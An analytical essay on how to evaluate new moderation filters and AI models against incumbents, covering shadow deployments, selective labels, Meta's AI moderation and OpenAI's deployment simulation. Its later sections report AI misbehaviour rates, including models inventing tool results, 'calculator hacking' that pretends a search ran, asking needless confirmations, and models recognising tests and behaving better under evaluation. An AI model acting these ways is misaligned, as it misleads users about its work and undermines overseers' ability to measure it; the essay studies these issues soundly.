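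For a failure that never appeared in the replay, the upper limit on its rate is $3/150{,}454$, or about one in 50,000, so a service could still have 20 such failures in a million messages. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the replay would have had a 22% chance of missing the failure. At that rate, a replay would need about 300,000 turns, or four days of traffic at the same volume, to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

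The calculation assumes that the grader recognises the failure whenever it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing any conclusion from zero events. If a grader has recall $R$, the upper limit becomes $3/(nR)$. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the limit, to one in 25,000 for the replay.

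The rule of three is also awkward for comparing two systems. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, it has no equally simple version for counts above zero, which tempts people to mix methods. Suppose a candidate fails zero times in $n$ turns and the incumbent fails twice. Using the rule of three for the candidate and the raw rate for the incumbent gives $3/n$ and $2/n$, so the system without any failures looks worse. Calculating the same kind of interval for both avoids this problem.

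Comparing systems takes more data than finding a single failure. Suppose that dropping the prompt check causes one new failure in every 100,000 turns and prevents none. An evaluator would have to replay about 790,000 turns, or ten to eleven days of this traffic, to have an 80% chance of seeing the six disagreements that the exact test needs. If the evaluator instead ran each placement on different users, without pairing, detecting a rise from one failure in 100,000 turns to two would take about 2.4 million turns for each placement.

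These numbers are manageable for a filter on a busy service, because the evaluator can run it on stored text. Replaying conversations with a new chat model, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), takes more compute because the model has to write every response again. For very rare behaviour, sampling soon becomes impractical. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding rare behaviour, drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts to get reliable examples, which was feasible partly because the model was tiny.

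*Estimating Tail Risks* reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe model, then correcting for how much more often that model produces each response than the real one would. This works only if the unsafe model misbehaves in the same ways as the real one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test. The method estimates the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Because the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts, it can forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many prompts as were tested. Such a forecast could warn a company about failures too rare to appear in two days of traffic, but it depends on the later prompts coming from the same kind of users.

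## Replacing moderation systems on running platforms

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, ran a new content filter in shadow beside the old one for three weeks before making the switch. The new filter would have passed about twice as many items without human review, while missing slightly fewer bad ones. Unlike in the Microsoft replay, human reviewers could check at least some of the decisions. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the switch in *PINSIEVE*, named after the new system.

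### Three weeks beside the old filter

At Pinterest, simple models first decide the easy cases, and PinSieve, a small model that reads images and text together, scores only the uncertain ones. Items that score below a threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to human reviewers. The old module passed 20.48% of these uncertain items, while PinSieve passed 41.99%, or 2.05 times as many. The estimated miss rate (the share of low-quality items that pass) fell slightly but stayed around 13%. Because the two miss rates are so close, the result nearly compares the systems at matched operating points.

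The 2.05-fold increase in items passed without review reduced reviewers' work by only 27%, as their share of the uncertain items fell from 79.52% to 58.01%. The 2.05 figure also counts everything PinSieve passed, including the bad items it missed, although Gao and colleagues call all of these items "non-actionable".

After the switch, review productivity rose by 25.7%, costs fell by 16.2%, and results arrived the same day instead of the next. A shadow deployment can't measure these changes, because reviewers keep working through the old filter's queue until the new filter takes over. The figures look like before-and-after comparisons, so they would also include the effects of any other changes in the reviewers' work at the time.

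The three weeks were worthwhile because the earlier tests had been too optimistic. The same training recipe passed 46.9% of items with a miss rate of 8.7% on stored data, but on live traffic it passed fewer items and missed a larger share of the bad ones.

During the shadow deployment, Pinterest also got human labels for many of PinSieve's mistakes without extra review, an advantage that many platforms lack. PinSieve passes more items than the old module did, so at least half of the items it would have passed still went to reviewers. If a candidate is stricter than the old system, nobody has reviewed the additional items it flags.

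### More removals at TikTok

Two 2025 papers from TikTok measure new video-moderation systems largely by how often the systems restrict a video or refer it to a moderator.

*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares new videos with a few known bad examples. When TikTok added it alongside the existing classifier, the number of moderation actions rose by 10.32% "without significant change of other key metrics". In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used this kind of retrieval to select videos, then had a video-capable language model judge them. In an A/B test on 12 types of violation, with the old or new system assigned at random, actions rose by an average of 41.27%, and precision by 19.16%.

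An increase in actions shows only that the system acts more often, which would also be true of a filter that had started removing harmless videos. Suppose a system takes $V$ actions with precision $p$, and there are $H$ harmful videos. It catches $Vp$ of them, so its recall is $Vp/H$. Nobody knows $H$, but in an A/B test of equal groups it should be about the same on both sides, and it cancels:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}} = \frac{V_{\text{new}}\,p_{\text{new}}}{V_{\text{old}}\,p_{\text{old}}}$$

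A platform can compare the recall of two systems without finding the videos that both missed. It needs only the number of actions each system took and a decent estimate of each system's precision.

For the retrieval system, 10.32% more actions would mean it caught more harmful videos unless precision fell by over 9%, for example from 90% to below 82%. If precision didn't change, wrong actions also rose by 10.32%. Liang and colleagues don't say whether precision was one of the "other key metrics".

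The second result looks stronger because the number of actions and their precision both rose. If the rise in precision is relative, correct actions rose by 68% ($1.4127 \times 1.1916 \approx 1.68$). Wrong actions also rose if the old system's precision was below roughly 60%, but Wang and colleagues don't report that precision. At an old precision of 50%, wrong actions would have risen by 14%, and at 80% they would have fallen by about two-thirds.

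The two gains may not have the same baseline. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain in precision to "the addition of ranker" (the second stage). That could mean they compared the full system with its own first stage instead of with the old system. If so, multiplying the two gains makes no sense. The 41.27% is also a simple average over violation types whose increases ranged from 22% to 66%, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

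They also report that the two-stage system needs only 1.5% of the compute required to run the language model on every video, a baseline they consider impractical. A company deciding whether to switch would want to know how much compute the new system needs compared with the conventional classifier it already runs.

Liang and colleagues tried to measure recall directly by checking 486 videos from three trends by hand. The retrieval system caught over 95% of the videos in each trend, and the classifier caught under 3%. The gap is too large to be chance, but they don't explain how they found the 486 videos. If they found most of them by looking for videos similar to the seeds, the retrieval system was bound to do well. The trends were also new, and a classifier trained on older violations is weakest on new trends. This is good evidence for using retrieval alongside the classifier to catch new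 trends, as TikTok did, but it doesn't show that retrieval could replace the classifier.

### What Xiaohongshu leaves out

Companies rarely publish enough to settle such questions, but *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) at least lists what it leaves out. SIRF is a language model that the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu uses to judge whether accounts are risky. For compliance reasons, the paper gives no absolute volumes, exact thresholds, business impact, breakdowns by channel or confidence intervals for the live system. It does report relative changes, the rough scale of the traffic, and how the experiment was randomised.

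When Xiaohongshu used SIRF to review frozen accounts, wrongful penalties fell by about 70%. That could mean a fall from 10% of frozen accounts to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. The 70% figure also doesn't measure how many risky accounts SIRF released, which matters because releasing every account would cut wrongful penalties by 100%.

The live experiment doesn't fill this gap. Xiaohongshu randomly assigned users either to the old policy or to a version in which SIRF released accounts it classified as harmless with high confidence. Weekly activity was higher in the second group, by a high single-digit to low double-digit percentage. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that SIRF recovered valuable users. But releasing frozen accounts will nearly always raise activity, even when the accounts belong to scammers. The rate of later violations among released accounts would have been a better measure.

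Platforms can reasonably keep exact thresholds secret, since publishing them would help people evade the filter. Publishing rounded figures for precision and confirmed violations would help evaders much less.

Wu and colleagues treat the live results cautiously and base their main claims on an offline test of 1,000 accounts. At 95% precision, SIRF found 71.3% of the risky accounts, compared with 56.2% for the baseline, which was the same model without the extra training on the platform's policies. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 11.7 to 18.5 points. This is decent evidence that the training helps, though the margin was much smaller on a second test set with equal numbers of each type of account. However, the test does not compare SIRF with the older decision-tree model whose decisions it now reviews, or with the old policy on freezing accounts.

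The labels in that test came from what the platform had done with each account, plus a random human re-check. Nearly 60% of the accounts were risky, so an earlier filter had presumably already selected them.

### Selective labels

Taking labels from the incumbent's own decisions can make a worse filter look better. Suppose that a platform runs a new filter in shadow beside its old one, with these results:

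| Flagged by | Posts | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Old filter only | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| New filter only | 300 | 180 | 120 |

Moderators have reviewed only the 900 posts that the old filter flagged, and 710 of these were harmful. On those labels, the old filter's recall is necessarily 100%, because nobody looked for harmful posts that it missed. The new filter's recall is 89% (630 of 710). If the platform also treats unreviewed posts as harmless, the new filter seems to have 370 false alarms, nearly twice the old filter's 190.

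Then moderators label the 300 posts that only the new filter flagged. With these labels included, the new filter caught 810 harmful posts and the old one caught 710, with 190 false alarms each. Of the 890 harmful posts now known, the old filter caught 80% and the new one 91%, so a platform that trusted the original labels would have kept the worse filter.

This is the selective labels problem, a name that goes back to *The selective labels problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) cites that paper and a 2018 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues among studies of the problem. The underlying issue is older. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes selective labels as a special case of sample selection bias, in which the data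 used to build or test a model differ systematically from the cases it will face.

The early work was about courts. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of algorithms that predict whether a defendant will fail to appear at trial. A court finds out only if the judge releases the defendant, so nobody can check the predictions for defendants who stayed in jail. Matching jailed defendants with released ones who have similar records doesn't fully solve this, because judges may also act on things that aren't in the record, and those things may be related to whether the defendant turns up.

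Platforms usually have an easier task. An unflagged post lacks a label only because nobody reviewed it, and a moderator can still read it the next day. A frozen account is more like a jailed defendant, because moderators can't find out what its owner would have posted if the platform had left it alone.

### How to get the missing labels

The remedy that takes the least work is to label a sample of the posts on which the filters disagree. In the example, moderators have already reviewed the 200 posts that only the old filter flagged and found 80 harmful. If they label a random 100 of the 300 that only the new filter flagged and find 60 harmful, the estimate for all 300 is 180, give or take about 24, which is well above 80. McNemar's test is a formal way to compare the filters when the gap is narrower and moderators have labelled every disagreement.

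Moderators who know that the old filter flagged a post may be too ready to agree with the filter. It is safer to mix the posts flagged by the old and new filters and hide which filter flagged each one, even though this means reviewing some posts twice.

To estimate how many harmful posts both filters miss, the platform has to audit a random sample of the posts neither flagged, because the filters don't disagree on those posts. Suppose there were 100,000 posts in total, of which neither filter flagged 98,800. Moderators read 1,000 of these and find two harmful ones. Each audited post stands for 98.8, so the estimate is about 198 missed posts, with a 95% interval from 24 to 714. The old filter's recall could then be anywhere from 44% to 78%, and the new filter's from 51% to 89%. This uncertainty doesn't change which filter ranks higher, because the jointly missed posts count equally against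 both. The audit helps the platform judge whether either filter is good enough, but moderators spend 998 of the 1,000 reviews on harmless posts.

A platform can make audits more efficient by choosing more posts from just below the threshold, where misses are likely, and correcting for this afterwards. If post $i$ had a probability $q_i$ of getting a label, it counts as $1/q_i$ posts. The estimated miss rate, as Gao and colleagues calculate it for PinSieve, is

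$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\sum_{\text{passed, harmful, labelled}} 1/q_i}{\sum_{\text{harmful, labelled}} 1/q_i}$$

A post that always goes to a reviewer has $q_i = 1$ and counts once, while an audited post that had a 1% chance of selection counts as 100. One harmful post with a tiny $q_i$ can dominate the estimate. Gao and colleagues cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. The platform also has to record each probability at the time of selection, since it may not be able to reconstruct them later.

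Reweighting works only if every post had some chance of being audited. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that this is rarely true under selective labels. For instance, data on released defendants never include those whom every judge would jail. A platform can avoid the problem by occasionally auditing even the posts its filter scores as safest.

The only direct way to learn what frozen accounts would have done is to randomly exempt a few accounts that the platform would normally freeze and watch what they do. If the platform exempts 100 accounts and 80 belong to scammers, it has knowingly let 80 scammers keep operating for the length of the test. This may be tolerable for mild spam with close monitoring, but no platform should do it for child exploitation.

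Xiaohongshu's experiment was a lower-risk but less informative version of this, because it released only accounts that SIRF classified as harmless with high confidence. It could show how those accounts behave, but provided no data on accounts that both SIRF and the old policy would freeze.

Selective labels can damage training as well as evaluation. Gao and colleagues retrained PinSieve on the cases it had got wrong. With the threshold set to pass half of all items, the retrained model missed 72% of the bad ones, compared with 16% after retraining on a random sample. The known errors were not representative of all errors, and the model learned this bias from them.

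### Users who have learned the old filter's gaps

Even with complete labels, the comparison uses traffic that the incumbent filter has helped to shape, because spammers and scammers learn what it blocks and write around it. A new filter with different gaps can therefore look much better in shadow testing than it will a few months after the switch, once they have adapted to it.

Suppose scammers post 1,000 messages a week and have learned to word them so that the old filter catches only 300. The new filter, running in shadow, catches 700. After the switch, scammers notice that their messages are disappearing and try other wordings, until the new filter catches only 450. The switch is still worthwhile, but the gain is 150 more messages caught a week instead of the 400 that the shadow deployment suggested.

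The data may also fail to show some of the old filter's strengths. If it reliably blocks links to certain scam sites, scammers will have stopped posting them. A new filter that can't recognise these links will score almost as well as if it could, but the links may return once the old filter is gone. In the earlier example, the 80 harmful posts that only the old filter caught could easily become several hundred.

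Evaders have little reason to change tactics while most of their posts still face the old filter, so an A/B test on a small share of traffic doesn't show how well the new filter will work once they adapt. After the switch, a platform can keep running the old filter without letting it block anything, and track how many harmful posts only the old filter would have caught. It should also measure the new filter again after some months. Red-teamers can give an earlier warning if they get equal time to attack both filters.

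The size of the effect is hard to predict. When Gao and colleagues left PinSieve unchanged in a simulation over six months of Pinterest data, it missed an average of 21.7% of bad items at a threshold that let through half of all items. Monthly retraining on a random sample lowered this to 17.7%, and retraining on a more carefully chosen sample lowered it to 13.3%. These results are consistent with traffic moving away from the data a fixed filter was trained on, but the extra training data might have helped even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

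If users adapt quickly, response speed may matter more than recall on the day of the switch. TikTok's retrieval system can handle a new trend within a day by adding seed videos, whereas updating the classifier takes about five days on average.

### Meta's human reviewers as the incumbent

Meta's existing moderation system includes older AI tools and thousands of decisions made by people. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company has paid moderators from firms such as Accenture to review posts. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems on Facebook and Instagram over the next few years and rely less on outside firms.

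According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta will move to AI-first enforcement only when the technology has consistently beaten the company's existing systems in all of Meta's tests. The existing systems are the right baseline for deciding whether to switch, and requiring better results in every test is demanding. But Meta chooses the tests and hasn't published them, so outsiders can't tell whether a system has met the condition.

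The announcement gives some early results. In one policy area, adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught twice as much violating content as the review teams and reduced the error rate by more than 60%. It also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and helped cut user reports of impersonation by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities.

None of these claims includes a denominator. Twice as many detections could mean a rise in recall from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. Part of the rise could come from the AI checking more posts, since people can read only what reaches their queue. A mistake rate that is 60% lower still produces more mistakes in total if the AI makes over 2.5 times as many decisions. The 5,000 scam attempts correspond to the "new filter only" row in the table above. To interpret that number, a reader would need to know how many of the 5,000 were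 false alarms and how many scams people caught that the AI missed.

A later statement by Meta suggests that the March examples were among the best results. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes the company as saying that its latest tests show an average of 13% fewer mistakes than humans and 10% more actual violations found. These gains are much smaller than the 60% and the doubling in the March examples. If the AI's mistake rate is only 13% lower, it will make more mistakes in total than people did once it makes about 15% more decisions.

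Meta has already replaced about half of human review requests with language models and plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The change could save billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputes that cost is the reason.

Employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian in November 2026 described a worse system than the test results suggest. They said the AI misreads context, especially in languages other than English, and that some teams have only half their former staff. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports their complaint that users now find it much harder to reach a person who can reverse a wrong decision. It also notes that Meta's figures come from internal tests,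 for which the company has published neither a definition of an error nor a list of languages.

Both accounts could be true, because an average improvement of 13% could include large gains in English and losses elsewhere. Meta's comparison may also cover only the first decision on a post, while users experience the whole process, including appeals. If human reviewers corrected most of their mistakes within a day and the AI's mistakes stand for weeks, users could be worse off even though the AI makes fewer mistakes.

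Outside counts can't establish whether a new moderation system makes more errors than the old one. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. As Infobae points out, these are only the cases that one organisation could document, and they need not be errors or the work of AI. The count may also have risen because more people had heard of the group.

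### What a sound human baseline would require

Claims that AI does better than people often rest on weak comparisons. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines for AI models and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and results, and the conditions they worked under. The same details would make Meta's claims much easier to assess.

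Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers' decisions count as the correct answers, the AI can at best match them, so "fewer mistakes than humans" must refer to other, less experienced people. If the reviewers are instead the baseline, someone else has to decide who was right when they and the AI disagree, ideally a separate panel that doesn't know which decision came from the AI.

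The models also learned from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder. If the answer key comes from the same reviewers, any mistake the models share with them counts as correct. The models could score very well while repeating the reviewers' errors on, for example, Arabic slang.

A comparison should also give people and AI the same information. In one of Meta's examples, someone took over an account by logging in from a new location, changing the password and editing the profile. Meta says that each change would look harmless in isolation to a person reviewing the account, whereas the AI identified the combination as a threat. If the reviewer could see only one change at a time, the example shows the value of seeing the changes together, and a screen that showed reviewers all of them might have helped as much. Similarly, contractors who have a few seconds per post are a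 realistic baseline for the existing system, but their results are a poor measure of what people can do.

The test posts should be a random sample of everything on the platform, including posts that nobody has flagged, with separate results for each language and type of violation. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its previous systems covered around 80 languages. In languages that the previous systems didn't cover, the baseline may be close to no moderation at all, which is easy to improve on.

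The human baseline may not last much longer. As Meta cuts its review teams, "current methods" will mean mostly AI, and any decline in the remaining teams' work would make the next AI system look better. Meta could preserve a reliable human baseline by keeping a panel of well-trained reviewers who judge a random sample of posts every month without seeing the AI's decisions. The panel could be tiny compared with the former workforce, as long as it included people who know each relevant language.

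## OpenAI's deployment simulation: predicting a new model from the old model's traffic

In June 2026, OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method for estimating before release how often a new model will misbehave. It replays conversations with the deployed model and has the new model write the next reply. The method predicted the direction of large changes in misbehaviour rates much better than OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts. But its forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2.

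### How the simulation works

Unlike in Microsoft's replay, the candidate here is the model itself rather than a filter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Delete the old model's reply and have the candidate answer instead.
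3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for an automatic grader, count how often each known misbehaviour occurs, and record these rates as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 to check a quotation, the researchers delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 check the quotation instead. They write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate of a misbehaviour when model $X$ continues conversations from model $Y$, and use it to forecast $r(X)$, the rate once $X$ is in use.

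OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were forms of misalignment, such as inventing the output of a tool. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, traffic from developers' own applications, and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

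### Two baselines for a forecast

The study's baselines are other forecasting methods. One is Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. If the candidate fails more often than the old model on the prompts about hate, the forecast is that hateful output will increase.

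Failure rates on such prompts are far higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the hate prompts, but only 39 of every 100,000 of its replies to real users were hateful. To convert one rate into the other, the researchers fitted a line for each category,

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the failure rate on the prompts and $q$ the rate in production. They had only three earlier models from which to estimate the two parameters, so the conversion is fragile. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 11.4.

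The prompts also favour the candidate, because they are examples of the older models' failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its jailbreak tests, where older models are expected to score worse because the attacks were designed to beat them.

The other baseline, the previous-rate baseline, assumes that every misbehaviour will be as common with the new model as it was with the old one. It requires no testing of the new model, so it is the natural minimum standard for a forecast, since a simulation that can't beat it adds nothing to what the company already knows from monitoring the old model.

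### Twelve directions out of thirteen

The researchers compared simulation with Challenging Prompts on three successive releases and nine categories of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism. None of the four models failed any of the extremism prompts, and the researchers counted ties as misses. That is fair in the sense that a test every model passes can't reveal a problem. But without extremism, simulation would score nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven out of ten, a much smaller difference.

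A paired test gives a similar result. The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and simulation was right in all five (mid-p = 0.03). Excluding extremism leaves only two disagreements, too few to show anything. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of change correctly nine times and simulation eight times.

The previous-rate baseline always predicts no change, so any comparison of directions leaves it out, even though it is the stronger of the two baselines.

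### Rates against the previous-rate baseline

To compare forecasts of the rates themselves, the researchers scored each one by how improbable it made the observed count. If $K$ of $N$ replies show a misbehaviour and the forecast was $p$, the loss per reply is

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

The loss is smallest when $p$ equals the observed rate. Simulation had a lower loss than the previous-rate baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. If chance alone decided which method had the lower loss in each category, simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time (p-value 0.66).

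Some of the results for GPT-5.4 are below, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's observed rate | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Simulation |
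| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Previous rate |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Previous rate |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Previous rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Previous rate |

The average loss depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours. Simulation would have had the lower average if the fabricated-facts category were excluded. But other measures also show little difference between the two methods. Across all 20 categories, the median forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 with either method.

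The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. But some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and almost any sensible forecast will capture that difference and so correlate highly with the observed rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline.

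### Where rates moved

Simulation was more accurate than the previous-rate baseline in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine categories with smaller changes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, argues that large changes are the most important to predict correctly. This is reasonable, because a forecast that always predicts no change can never warn anyone. But including only categories with large changes puts the previous-rate baseline at a disadvantage, because by definition it is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them. Nudging each old rate up or down at random would beat the baseline about half the time, and would win in at least eight of 11 categories about 11% of the time.

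A developer also can't know before the release which rates will move, so it needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. Simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. In four of them, the rate did change that much in the predicted direction. In one it fell by less than predicted, and in the other three it rose despite a forecast of a large fall. Simulation did not forecast a change of this size in the right direction for seven of the 11 large changes that occurred.

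### If OpenAI had reported only the weaker baseline

The old model's rates forecast the new model's behaviour as well as simulation did on average, and they took almost no work to obtain. Readers would not have known this if OpenAI had compared simulation only with Challenging Prompts. They would have seen that simulation predicted 12 directions correctly while Challenging Prompts predicted seven, that its rates were more accurate in six of nine categories, and that the p-value was 0.047. They would have concluded that simulation was better than the available alternative, and a developer might have stopped looking at the old model's rates.

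The paper's abstract names only the weaker baseline, and OpenAI's announcement gives results against the previous-rate baseline only for categories with large changes. The full paper reports the overall result clearly.

The paper also reports how sensitive the result was to mistakes in the baselines. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release. Those forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 against the previous rates and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts). The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. These did better (p = 0.20 against the previous rates and 0.006 against Challenging Prompts).

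After looking at the outcomes, the team found two errors that had each made a baseline look worse than it was. A coding error had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates, and fixing it raised the p-value for that comparison from 0.006 to 0.047. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation's forecast of 127.2 look closer than GPT-5.2's rate to the observed 322.3. Correcting the entry reduced the number of categories where the simulation was closer from 12 to 11 and raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

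OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered. That is somewhat generous, because the results come from the April forecasts, and only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a drop of about 85%, when the rate actually tripled.

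The researchers traced errors like this one by running a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations. This splits the error of the forecast into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{change in traffic}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

The traffic factor compares the same model in the same simulator on old and new conversations. The environment factor compares simulated and real replies to the new conversations, so it measures how far the simulator differs from the real service. The two factors can partly cancel each other out.

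The largest errors came mostly from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the real service, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because improving a simulator is easier than predicting what users will ask. However, developers can separate the sources of error only after a release, so they can't use this method to identify which current forecast is wrong.

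Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automatic search later found it in a simulation of that release, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. But this is one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, so it is little evidence of how many others the search would miss.

For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new misalignment was more common than about one in 35,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in their 700,000 conversations. The conclusion assumes that the search finds any behaviour that appears at least ten times, which they haven't tested.

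### The incumbent's rate is a moving target

A deployed model has no single rate of misbehaviour to use as the previous-rate baseline. In week-by-week comparisons, the typical variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Switching models mattered more only for the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile.

In an invented example, an incumbent produces 40 hateful replies per 100,000 in one week, 70 in the next and 55 in the third, and its replacement is forecast to produce 50. The replacement looks 25% worse than the incumbent if the baseline is the first week and 29% better if it is the second. A developer could pick the week that suits its preferred decision, deliberately or by accident.

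The rates could change because users ask different questions during exams or elections, or because OpenAI changes its models' standing instructions or makes other adjustments while a model is in use. The researchers can't separate these causes. In their own test, the GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January and the measurement of GPT-5.4 began on 12 March, so both the simulation and the baseline used traffic that was at least 40 days old. They now think they should have used the most recent conversations.

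Newer traffic helps, but it is safer to run the incumbent and the candidate on the same conversations and compare the two simulations. Any peculiarity of that week's traffic or of the simulator then affects both. Pozzobon and colleagues proposed the same remedy for Perspective scores.

OpenAI used this approach in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), having both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, continue GPT-5.5's conversations. The two models produced disallowed content about equally often overall. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI treated these as the only significant changes, but it used a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons, which would produce one false positive on average across ten categories.

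Comparing the published forecasts directly would have been misleading, because OpenAI changed the simulation considerably between the two system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies, and the card for GPT-5.6 forecast 8.6, a 6.5-fold drop. The side-by-side simulation found no significant change in harassment.

Because of those changes, OpenAI also said it could not fairly check its forecast for GPT-5.5, the next model, against what happened. This check after release makes the method more accountable than an ordinary safety test. Keeping the old simulator and graders until the check is complete would make a fair comparison possible.

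### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote the prompts.

To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and 99–100% of traditional tests, which ranged from contest mathematics to scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

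A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of the scheming tests. The simulated rate may be lower because the simulation left out some of the oddities of real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models become suspicious when tools return errors or a file changes unexpectedly.

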